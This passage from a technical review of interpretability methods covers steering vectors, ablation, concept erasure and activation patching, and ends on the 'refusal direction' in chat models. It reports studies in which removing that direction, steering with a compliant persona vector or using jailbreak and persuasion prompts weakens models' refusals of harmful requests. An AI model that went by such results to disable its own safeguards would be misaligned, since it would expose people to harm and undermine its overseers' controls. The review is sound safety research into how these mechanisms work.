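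### Whether related behaviours stay put

Campbell and Fiske required that measures of different traits should differ. Similarly, steering one behaviour should leave related behaviours unchanged. In the worked example, an experimenter who measured both the concept and length would find that steering changed length three times as much as it changed the concept.

Luo and colleagues tested their sycophancy vectors this way on 64 science facts, with two prompts for each fact, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. They used two models and two scoring methods. Steering raised the correct answer's score in all four combinations when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of them when the user was right. A vector that makes a model contradict its users would produce this pattern, and in a test with only mistaken users, its effect would look like factual correction.

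The results were different when people rated the written replies. In DeepSeek, steering increased correct replies to mistaken users by 17 percentage points without reducing correct replies to users who were right. In Qwen, it changed almost nothing. The interpretation therefore depends partly on how researchers score the answers.

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of specificity. Steering has general specificity if it preserves unrelated abilities such as mathematics, control specificity if it preserves closely related behaviours, and robust specificity if it also preserves those behaviours on unusual or hostile inputs. Goyal and Daumé steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They tested whether the models still refused harmful requests, which is the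 related behaviour, using both plain requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

The table shows results for the mean difference before and after steering. Safety is 1 minus the harmfulness score another model gave the replies.

| Model | Compliance with harmless requests | Safety on harmful requests | Safety on harmful requests with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
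| Llama 8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Safety changed little in most models on plain harmful requests. With jailbreaks, it fell in all four models, and the other four steering methods also reduced it in every model. Goyal and Daumé report a similar pattern for vectors that make models rely more on information in the prompt. Steered models still answered well when the prompt had no such information, but irrelevant information misled them more often.

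A vector that lowers every tendency to refuse could produce the results in the table. Suppose a model refuses when an internal score is above 0. A harmless request that looks suspicious scores 1, a plain harmful request scores 6, and a harmful request with a jailbreak scores 2. If steering subtracts 3 from every score, the model complies with the harmless request and the jailbreak but still refuses the plain harmful request. It refuses only because that request started far above the threshold, so the refusal isn't evidence that the vector distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Goyal and Daumé's plot of activations in Qwen supports this account, since harmful requests with jailbreaks lie much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones do. Tests of related behaviours are therefore most informative on inputs where the model is close to changing its answer.

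A vector may be correctly labelled even if steering with it also changes a related behaviour. If a model represents two concepts as one, as Bertolazzi and colleagues argue about validity and plausibility, changing one will change the other.

### A handle on behaviour and a variable the model uses

Adding a vector can reliably change a model's behaviour even if the model never computes anything like that vector. Suppose a shopkeeper keeps a running total on paper, and someone secretly changes it from 12 to 20. A shopkeeper who uses the paper will then write 23 if the next item costs 3, or 25 if it costs 5. Pushing the shopkeeper's hand to write 23 gives the same result in the first case but the wrong one in the second. A vector represents a variable, and not just a way to control behaviour, if later steps use the edited value correctly.

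Shih and colleagues found such a variable in a language model they trained to follow a sequence of moves and write the state after each one. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the model's activation without changing the written text. The model then predicted the bit that the next move would produce from the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for control edits. When they kept the edit but changed the move, the prediction changed to match the new move.

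They also steered the model for the first version with a function vector, which produced the intended next state on 64% of new examples. The two interventions had similar effects on the output, but only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the 16 dimensions where they had edited the bit. The steering therefore worked mainly through some other route, though later layers may still have converted part of the vector into a change in the bit.

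Their experiments on ordinary word tasks support the same conclusion. In each of two models, they compared activations on prompts with correct examples, such as verbs with their past tenses, and on prompts with shuffled answers. The effective function vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the two activations at the same layer. Scaled down to that length, the vectors had less than 2% of the effect of restoring the correct activations in all the remaining layers. Replacing the activation at a single layer with the correct one also had almost no effect. In Qwen, a function vector for a different task, scaled to the same length, worked at least as well as the right one. These results show only that successful steering did not recreate the natural activation at that point, since the model may represent the task at other tokens or across several layers.

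To apply the stricter test to a concept such as sentiment, a researcher has to predict how later steps should use the changed value. The researcher could edit the activation for a review once, then ask the model for a star rating, whether the customer was pleased, and whether the customer was disappointed. If the vector makes the sentiment used by the model more positive, the rating should rise, and the answers should shift towards "yes" for pleased and "no" for disappointed. A vector that only makes "yes" or cheerful words more likely would fail to produce at least one of these changes.

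## What ablation shows

A steering vector can change an answer through a route that the model does not normally use. Ablation partly avoids this problem because the researcher only removes a direction and checks whether the behaviour remains. If a model still judges reviews correctly without its "sentiment direction", it did not need that direction for the task. If its judgements fail, the direction may have carried sentiment or something else that the task needs.

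### Ways of removing a direction

The formula from the first section, h → h − (v·h)v, sets the projection score to 0, which can be a misleading value. In the example there, the average negative review scored −0.2 and the midpoint between the groups was 2.3. Setting every score to 0 therefore makes every review look negative to the later layers. The model might then call all reviews negative, and a researcher could mistake this for a loss of information. Replacing the score with its average avoids the problem:

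h → h − [v·(h − μ)]v

Here μ is the average activation over both groups. Every review now scores 2.3, and the activation (2, 1) becomes (2.18, 1.24).

Either formula makes the two groups' averages equal if v is the mean difference, but usually leaves a difference if v comes from a probe. In the two-number example from the section on extraction methods, the mean difference Δμ was (1, 0) and the probe pointed along (1, −0.9). Removing the probe's direction leaves a mean difference of (0.45, 0.50), 67% as long as before, and a new probe could still reach an AUROC of 0.63. At the typical angles that Mehrafarin and Konstas found between a probe's weights and its pattern, removing the weights would leave 95% to 97% of the mean difference.

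One remedy is to train a probe, remove its direction, train another on what is left, and continue until no probe beats chance. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020) used this procedure to remove properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google, and measured how BERT's word predictions changed. It found that a probe's high accuracy does not mean the model uses the information for its main task. However, each round removes another direction, so the damage to other information in the activations grows.

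Belrose and colleagues derived a one-step alternative in *LEACE* (2023). It removes all covariance between the activations and the label while changing the activations as little as possible on average. For a yes-or-no concept, their formula reduces to

h → h − [w·(h − μ) / w·Δμ] Δμ

where w = Σ⁻¹Δμ is the linear discriminant. In the terms of Haufe and colleagues, LEACE measures the concept with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern. A variant called Oracle LEACE uses the true label of each example and subtracts only the difference between the group averages. The table compares three methods on the two-number example, with groups of equal size.

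| Method | Effect on the first number | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement by the mean | Makes it constant | 1.25 |
| LEACE | Keeps the part that the second number predicts | 0.44 |
| Oracle LEACE | Shifts each group by half the difference | 0.25 |

After LEACE, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess. But *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative when measured by AUROC. Suppose every positive example scores 0 after erasure, while nine out of ten negative examples score −1 and the tenth scores 9. Both groups average 0, yet the AUROC is 0.9. Later layers of a network are nonlinear, so they could use a difference like this.

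### Why removal may change nothing

In the worked example from the section on stability, contrast pairs differ by 1 in the concept and by 3 in length, so the mean difference points along (1, 3)/√10. Removing this direction turns the concept vector (1, 0) into (0.9, −0.3), which has 95% of the original magnitude. If the later layers depend only on the concept, two texts of equal length that differed by 1 in the concept before ablation still differ by 0.9 after it, so the behaviour hardly changes. A researcher could easily conclude that the model does not use the concept, even though the ablation mostly removed information about length.

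The same ablation has the opposite result on the original contrast pairs. The difference along the concept becomes 0.9 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 0, so the model can no longer distinguish the members of a pair, and the direction looks necessary. If the length difference is reversed, the difference along the concept grows to 1.8. The outcome therefore depends on whether the test prompts contain the same confound as the training pairs. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly distinguishes removing information from a dataset as a whole from removing it within each stratum of a task. In this example, the ablation removes the information from the dataset as a whole but not among texts of equal length.

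Redundancy is another cause of null results. Suppose a model classifies a review as favourable if either of two components is above a threshold. When both are, removing one does not change the classification, even though the model uses both. Sometimes the redundancy only appears after the ablation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite evidence that normally inactive parts of a model can take over when researchers disable an earlier part. Later layers can also write the same information back into the residual stream after an ablation at one layer. Researchers can address this by ablating at many layers, and they can test for redundancy by removing the candidate directions together as well as separately.

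### Suppressed answers in Minerva-7B

Davide and Collovà report a null result in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026). They planted falsehoods in 125 prompts for Minerva-7B, a language model trained mainly on Italian and English. One prompt asked how many inhabitants London, the capital of France, has. For 25 of the model's 29 wrong answers, the correct name still ranked among the ten most likely words in a readout of layers 19 to 29. They call these 25 answers suppressed.

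The readout, known as a Jacobian lens, also gives a direction for each word. Moving an activation along that direction makes the model more likely to output the word. The researchers removed several directions from layers 19 to 29 and had the model answer again. One direction came from a linear probe that distinguishes true premises from false ones.

| Direction removed | Correct answers restored | Outputs changed |
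|---|---|---|
| False answer | 11 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Linear probe | 0 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Random | 0 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Unrelated word | 0 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Correct answer | 0 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

Davide and Collovà conclude that a direction can be decodable without causally controlling the model's output. Their result is consistent with that, but the null result for the probe has other possible explanations. The probe's accuracy peaked at 77% in layer 10 and was only about 61% in the layers where they removed its direction. The model may already have used the information before those layers. Removing the direction of a probe's weights can also leave most of the mean difference in place, as the calculation above shows.

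The comparison has a more basic problem. The probe detects that a premise is false, and there is little reason to expect a model to correct a falsehood after losing that signal. A better test would use the 96 prompts that the model answered correctly despite the planted falsehood. If the model depended on the signal, it should start accepting falsehoods it had rejected.

The 11 restored answers are also less surprising than they look, because the direction for the false answer is defined by its effect on a particular word. In a check of the method, Davide and Collovà removed the direction for the correct name from prompts that the model had answered correctly. The name disappeared from 99 of 116 answers, and one output read "The Divine Comedy was written by an Italian author named Italian". In the main experiment, removing the direction for the false name probably led the model to give its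 next candidate, which was often the correct one. The restored answers are good evidence that the correct name ranked close behind the false one, but they are little evidence of how the model represents truth. The intervention also made three of the 25 answers worse.

None of the controls is ideal. Removing the direction for the correct answer was very unlikely to restore that answer, and the other two controls changed far fewer outputs than removing the direction for the false answer did. A stricter control would be to remove the direction for a second wrong answer to which the model also assigned a high probability.

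### Separating what a probe reads from what a model uses

Removing a whole direction doesn't show which part of it matters. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a truth direction into sparse autoencoder features and removed different groups of them. They used the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Although the model had instructions to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true or false, the direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

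The researchers ranked the 16,384 features in two ways. The first ranking used the size of the dot product between the feature's direction and the probe's. The second used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which measures how much a small change in the feature would affect the answer. The top 200 features in the two rankings shared only 22 members, though that is well above the two or three expected by chance.

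Tiwari and colleagues then compared three groups of equal size. Shared features were near the top of both the probe and gradient rankings. Probe-only features were the probe's highest-ranked features that were not near the top of the gradient ranking, and the third group was a random sample of the remaining features. Removing shared features flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing probe-only features flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When the researchers chose the features on half of the data and removed them on the other half, the shares of answers flipped were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%. The order stayed the same, but the advantage of shared features over probe-only features was much smaller.

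In a further comparison, every group had 16 features. The table shows averages over five runs. The shift in the probe's score is relative to its original value.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
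| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The first group is based on both how strongly each feature is active and how closely it aligns with the probe. It had the largest effect on both the probe's score and the model's answers. The study is therefore evidence against reading a probe's weights as a list of what the model uses, but not against using probes to find causally relevant features. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the direction itself has an effect.

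The shared features were partly chosen for their predicted effect on the answer, so one would expect removing them to flip more answers than removing probe-only features. This selection can't fully explain their advantage, because removing the features with the highest gradients flipped only 5.4% of the answers. The random features are a weak control, since removing them left the model's predictions almost unchanged. Most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given text, and removing an inactive feature does nothing.

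The flips are also harder to interpret because most went in one direction. Of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the features are causal. But the model had answered "True" 710 times, so 12% of the "True" answers flipped, compared with 4% of the "False" ones. Feature strengths are also normally zero or positive, so setting a feature that favours "True" to zero can only push the answer towards "False". Setting each feature to its average strength instead would help show whether the flips came from losing information about each statement or from a general push towards "False".

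### Damage and correlated properties

An ablation can also change behaviour by disrupting the model in general. Tiwari and colleagues checked that every output was still "True" or "False", which rules out the most obvious kind of breakdown. Testing unrelated abilities is a stronger check. If removing a "sentiment direction" also stops a model from adding two numbers, its failure to judge reviews is weak evidence that the direction represents sentiment.

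As in steering, a control direction needs to have side effects similar to those of the concept direction. A random vector of the same length is an especially poor control for ablation, because the size of the change depends on how much of the activation lies along the ablated direction. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts for an average of 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length. A concept direction may account for far more, so removing it could disturb the model more even if the concept were irrelevant.

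Testing unrelated abilities won't reveal whether ablation impaired a task by removing a correlated property that the task needs. For example, a model might use length to judge how thorough a review is. Removing a "quality direction" that mostly follows length would then impair those judgements without affecting arithmetic. Researchers can compare reviews of equal length, or use an erasure method that protects a second property. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes one such method, SPLINCE, which removes the linear information about a concept while preserving the covariance between the activations and a task label.

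In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) report a very large ablation effect that may come partly from correlated properties. They gave Qwen2.5-7B pairs of questions that swap cause and effect, which changes the correct answer. They then removed the few directions along which the two questions in a pair differ most from a late layer of the model. This reduced the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the two questions by 96.3% over 30 pairs. Removing directions found with similar questions that use made-up words reduced it by 31.7%, LEACE reduced it by 21.6%, and removing random directions did not reduce it.

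Ding and Zhang conclude that the model uses these directions to compare the two questions. However, they chose the directions to capture as much as possible of the difference between the questions in each pair. Removing them makes the activations more alike, so the predictions would probably become more alike whatever the directions represent. LEACE, which targets only the answer label, had a much smaller effect. This suggests that most of the reduction came from other differences within the pairs, such as the order in which the two events appear.

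In the steering test, changing the component along the main direction by up to two standard deviations shifted accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points on questions where the evidence in the prompt contradicts common sense. A direction can therefore have a large effect in an ablation test and almost none in a steering test, even in the same model and layer.

### The subspace patching illusion

Makelov and colleagues describe a way in which a direction can pass a causal test without carrying the signal that the model normally uses. They study activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on one input but replaces part of its activation with the value from another input. Patching along a unit vector v from input A into input B gives

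h_B → h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

Ablation is closely related, but replaces the component with zero or an average instead of the value from another input.

Makelov and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that copies a number. It turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x). Its output is 0 times the first number, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, which equals x. The signal passes through the third number. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so they call it disconnected. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so they call it dormant.

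The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected number with the dormant one. With input 1, the activation is (1, 0, 1). Patching along v from a run with input 5 changes the activation to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third number alone would also give 5, but patching only the first or second would leave the output unchanged. The experiment makes v look like the place where the network stores its input, although the patch works by activating a normally inactive pathway.

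Ablation has the same weakness. Removing v from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. The direction v therefore appears necessary, even though the third number, which carries the signal, has not changed.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The model has to complete sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and then describe John giving something to someone. The correct completion is the name that has appeared only once, in this case Mary. Earlier work had found that the model depends on a signal for which name came first. They trained one direction to carry this signal in the residual stream after layer 8 and another inside that layer's MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. The earlier work had found no significant role for this MLP in the task.

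The MLP computes 3,072 numbers and multiplies them by a matrix to produce the 768 it adds to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on its output. To test for the illusion, the researchers removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions and patched again. Every part of the residual stream can affect some later component, so there they removed the part that has no effect on which tokens three important attention heads attend to. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

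| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on its disconnected part, which cannot influence the output by itself. Patching the entire MLP activation even helped the model slightly. The residual-stream direction's effect hardly depended on its disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues expect such illusory directions to be common in MLPs that lie between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They found a direction with a stronger effect even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which makes it hard to argue that these directions reflect something the MLP learned.

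### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that activations normally vary along some directions that don't affect the next step, so a faithful representation can also have a disconnected part. In their view, the examples simply show how networks distribute information.

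Wu and colleagues argue that the proposed test would reject even the third number in the tiny network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. That number's direction is (0, 0, 1), and the part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch from 5 into 1 with this shorter vector, the output rises from 1 to 1.8, only 20% of the original change. But the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and they didn't rescale theirs. With the vector scaled to that length, the output is 5 and the whole effect remains. They say in a footnote that scaling would make the loss of effect larger, but it removes the loss.

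The test doesn't work well for Makelov and colleagues in this network either. Removing the disconnected part of the illusory direction and scaling the rest gives the same vector, so that direction also passes. This network outputs a single number, so only one direction can affect the output, and the test cannot separate the two cases. GPT-2 does not have this problem because its MLP outputs 768 numbers.

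Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model solves the task 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of nearly half the model's preference is substantial for one component, since several components usually contribute to a signal.

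In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues changed the facts a model states, for example making it say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return the answer from the other prompt, and would probably not work for other facts. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) partly accept this in the conference version of their paper, where they write that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both Wu and colleagues' reply and the conference version, which keeps the word "illusion".

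The two sides largely agree on the measurements but disagree about what counts as a representation. Wu and colleagues reproduced the contrast in GPT-2, where the trained direction changed about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The MLP could contain two directions that both carry the position of the names and normally cancel each other out. A patch along one of them would then reveal real structure. Makelov and colleagues concede that their data allow this reading but consider it unlikely, because it would require almost exact cancellation, probably in many MLPs. They also acknowledge that which direction counts as illusory in the tiny network depends on the choice of coordinates. For real models, they assume that attention heads and MLPs are meaningful units.

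The dispute matters less for most concept directions, because they come from the residual stream. Every earlier contribution at a given token passes through this stream, so a signal cannot bypass a patch there as it can bypass a patch to an MLP. Makelov and colleagues still recommend evidence beyond the final output, and they provide some for their own residual-stream direction. The attention heads that produce the position signal write to this direction, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects where the later heads attend. Both directions also clearly separate prompts by which name comes first. The part of the activation that varies with the position of the names is therefore largely the part that changes the answer.

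## The refusal direction, a causal direction with a disputed meaning

Chat models learn in training to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed a direction in each chat model they studied by subtracting the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean activation on harmful ones. Ablating this direction largely stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and steering along it made the model refuse harmless ones.

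The two results together are better evidence than either alone. General damage from the ablation would not explain why adding the same direction makes a model decline to give a cake recipe. If steering worked only through a pathway the model does not normally use, ablation would probably have little effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) also reports effects from both interventions in three models. The direction therefore causally affects refusal, but researchers disagree about what it represents.

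### What the contrast leaves open

In such a contrast, the model refuses most of the harmful instructions and accepts most of the harmless ones, so harm and refusal are almost perfectly aliased, in Jayabahu's sense. The two sets may also differ in the style of the request, and they do differ in the wording of the reply the model is about to give.

Prompts on which harm and refusal come apart can help. Suppose harm adds a vector c to the activation, and a decision to refuse adds a perpendicular vector d. Comparing groups of prompts should then give these differences:

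| Groups compared | Expected difference |
|---|---|
| Refused harmful minus accepted harmless | c + d |
| Refused harmless minus accepted harmless | d |
| Refused harmful minus accepted harmful | d |

Joad and colleagues made all three comparisons in Gemma 2 9B. The last two should give the same direction, but the cosine between the resulting directions was only about 0.28. Sampling noise cannot explain such a low value. Given the split stabilities of 0.77 and 0.86, two estimates of a single direction should have a cosine of about 0.81.

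The standard refusal direction, from the first row, had a cosine of 0.12 with the direction from harmless prompts and 0.47 with the one from harmful prompts. Under the simple model, the first cosine implies that d is about an eighth as long as c, and the second implies that it is about half as long, so the model is evidently too simple for these prompts. A harmless request that gets refused usually sounds dangerous, and a harmful request that gets answered may be mild or disguised, so more than refusal differs in both comparisons.

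### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after a few formatting tokens from the chat template. At each token, they averaged the activations separately for refused harmful instructions and accepted harmless ones. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for accepted harmful instructions and for refused harmless ones.

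At the last token of the instruction, the model's representations of harmful instructions it accepted were closer to those of harmful instructions it refused. By the last token of the prompt, they were closer to those of harmless instructions it accepted. Refused harmless instructions showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that the model represents harm first and refusal a few tokens later. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the later token may also represent harm, and that the model may have misjudged these instructions.

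The pattern may not hold in every model. In the Gemma data from Joad and colleagues, taken from a token near the end of the prompt, refused harmless and refused harmful prompts differ from accepted harmless prompts in directions with a cosine of only 0.12. At that cosine, refused harmless prompts would be closer to refused harmful prompts than to accepted harmless ones only if their difference from the accepted prompts were more than four times as large as that of the refused harmful prompts, which seems unlikely.

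Zhao and colleagues then took a mean difference at each of the two tokens and called the results the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was about 0.1. The low cosine similarity is weak evidence that the directions represent two concepts, because activations at different tokens carry different information anyway. Steering along either direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so a test that counts only refusals cannot distinguish the two directions.

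A second task could do this. After each instruction, the researchers asked whether the instruction could cause harm, and the model was supposed to answer "Certainly" or "No".

| Instruction | Unsteered answer | Steered along the harmfulness direction | Steered along the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

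The harmfulness direction therefore produces a refusal in one task and "Certainly" in the other. A vector that only made refusal words more likely could not do both. This result resembles the stricter steering test described earlier, in which later steps must use a changed value correctly. The refusal direction produces "No" whatever the instruction, so it seems to act on the reply rather than on the judgement of harm. The name "refusal direction" is still slightly inaccurate, because answering "No" to a question is not refusing to answer it. Swapping the meanings of "Certainly" and "No" would show how much of each effect comes from the words themselves.

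*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports mixed results on a similar task. Steering along a harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. In a repeat of the Llama test with steering vectors of matched length and a random control direction, the harm direction flipped no replies and pushed them towards "safe", so Reblitz-Richardson bases the causal claim on Qwen alone. The Llama result shows that the effect can depend on details of the steering, but it does not refute Zhao and colleagues, who used other models.

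Better evidence that the harmfulness direction tracks harm comes from cases in which the model accepts harmful prompts. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the activations at the end of the instruction. It correctly classified 75% of the harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content, classified 17.8% correctly. The harm signal also changed little after training that made a model accept harmful instructions. A detector that only followed the model's decision to refuse would have failed in both cases. The direction could still be tracking something that often accompanies harm, such as dangerous vocabulary, which remains in the prompt whatever the model decides.

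### What the refusal direction depends on

Reblitz-Richardson also asked which information earlier in the network changes the projection onto the refusal direction. The main experiment used OLMo-3-7B and 42 pairs of similar requests, each with one harmful and one harmless request, such as embezzling an employer's funds and managing them honestly. Reblitz-Richardson patched activations from one request into the other and measured the change in two projection scores, one for refusal and one for the model's approval or disapproval in moral judgments.

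The patches were then restricted to a growing set of directions that distinguish moral from neutral text. The table shows how much of the full patch's effect remained.

| Moral directions patched | Moral judgement score | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Patching a single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, at least as much as patching all 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model depends on perceiving harm and not on wider moral knowledge. The difference between the two columns is uncertain, since a 95% interval for a closely related contrast runs from −0.07 to 0.39. The harm direction also leaves about two-thirds of the effect on refusal unexplained, so harm is only the largest input identified so far.

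The experiment also relies on an untested assumption about what the refusal direction means. It measures what changes the projection score, not what makes the model refuse. In a separate test, OLMo refused only about 17% of requests even at the highest level of harmful intent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal, compared with 0.59 for harm alone. The same method therefore produces directions that depend on different information in different models.

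### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, for instance because a question is incomplete or treats the model as a person with a body. Joad and colleagues extracted a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. In Gemma, directions from separate samples of the same category had an average cosine of about 0.98. Directions from different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that the model cannot carry out or understand.

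Cosines near 0.5 are weak evidence that the categories share anything. Ten of the 11 directions are a category's average minus the average for the same pool of benign prompts. If the averages for two categories and the benign pool are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two directions are then 60° apart and their cosine is 0.5, even if the categories have nothing in common except differing from the benign prompts.

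Steering gives better evidence. At the highest strength in Gemma, all 11 directions made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of benign ones. Nearly everything gets a refusal at that point, so differences between the directions could not show up. Lower strengths are more informative:

| Directions | Strength | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
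| Seven for safety and content policy | 30 | 95–99% | 56–82% |
| Four others | 30 | 91–96% | 38–40% |
| Four others | 60 | 94–100% | 47–71% |

The other four directions need roughly twice the strength to reach a similar trade-off, as expected if a single component drives refusal and these directions contain about half as much of it.

Joad and colleagues attribute the similar trade-offs to a core of sparse autoencoder features that all the categories share. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features whose activity best distinguished refused harmful prompts from accepted benign ones. In one layer, 893 features appeared on all 11 lists. This count may exaggerate the overlap. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, report that an autoencoder of this kind uses about 91 of its roughly 16,000 features at a time. Many features may therefore never be active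 at the token in question. These features would all score zero, and they could fill the ends of all 11 lists in the same order. Steering with only the top ten features per category avoids this problem, and it raised refusals far more than steering with random features did.

Ablation separated the categories more clearly. Removing one category's direction often left other kinds of refusal in place, and the results varied greatly between models. Removing a direction derived from a mixture of categories had a much broader effect. The categories therefore probably share a component that matters for refusal, but no category's direction captures the whole mechanism.

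Other work is also evidence against a unique refusal direction. *Minionese* (2026) describes a study by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found cones of directions that can all mediate refusal. Each cone contains every positively weighted combination of a few basis vectors. Finding many such directions is partly unsurprising, since a vector close to an effective one will usually be effective too. But the study also reports several directions that act independently of one another, which a single mechanism would not explain.

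### How the model refuses

Steering along the directions for different categories also changed the reasons models gave for refusing. Steering Gemma along the direction for requests that need abilities the model lacks made it cite its limitations in every refusal, even though the requests were harmful. Steering it along the direction for incomplete requests made it say the request was unclear in 76% of replies. The pattern was weaker in Llama, which still cited safety most often under several of the non-safety directions. Another language model classified the replies to 25 prompts per direction.

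Khindkar and Povarova tested the effect on wording while holding the decision to refuse nearly constant. They gave Gemma 2 9B ten prompts about itself, for instance about its hidden instructions, which it already declines to reveal. Adding the mean difference between harmful and neutral prompts raised safety vocabulary, such as "harmful" and "illegal", from 2.55 to 10.37 matches per 100 tokens. Random vectors of the same length gave 1.13 to 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the prompts.

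Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the direction carries information about the style of a refusal. Their result also fits the idea that the direction represents harm, because a model that represents a request as harmful will naturally mention harm when it refuses. Asking the steered model whether the request could cause harm, as Zhao and colleagues did, would help distinguish these interpretations.

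### Dependence on persona

A direction's effect also depends on the rest of the model's state. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) extracted a direction for a compliant persona and steered two models along it. The refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts fell from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen2.5-7B. However, 56% of Llama's replies were degenerate, for example incoherent, so not all of the drop was compliance. They did not compare the persona direction with a random one, so general disruption could account for part of the drop.

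In Llama, adding the refusal direction in an earlier layer than the persona vector barely restored refusals (2.6%), while adding it in a later layer restored them to 42.8%. Zhong and Li infer that the model still computes refusal but the persona prevents its expression. Their results do show that the refusal direction is not sufficient for refusal, since a change in later layers can override it.

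They regard another test as their strongest evidence. Removing the persona direction restored refusals in Llama to 96.8%, but they removed it in the same layer where they had just added it. With u as the persona's unit vector, the two steps together give

(h + αu) − [u·(h + αu)]u = h − (u·h)u

The steering term cancels, leaving an ordinary ablation of the persona direction. The result therefore shows that Llama refuses normally without its natural persona component in that layer, which is evidence that refusal does not need it. Removing the direction two layers later is a better test. It restored the refusal rate to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left it at 1.6%, so most of the added vector's effect passes through the persona direction in later layers. It is still unknown whether a model's own persona controls its refusals in ordinary use.

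### Commands and statements

An argument from an online forum holds that the refusal direction tracks grammar rather than danger. Its evidence comes from 20 sets of four sentences that cross two factors. The content is harmful or neutral, for example bombs or candles, and the register is a command to write a tutorial or a statement about the object. The analysis scored all 80 sentences along a direction in each of nine models and calculated partial eta squared for each factor:

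η² = factor variation / (factor variation + unexplained variation)

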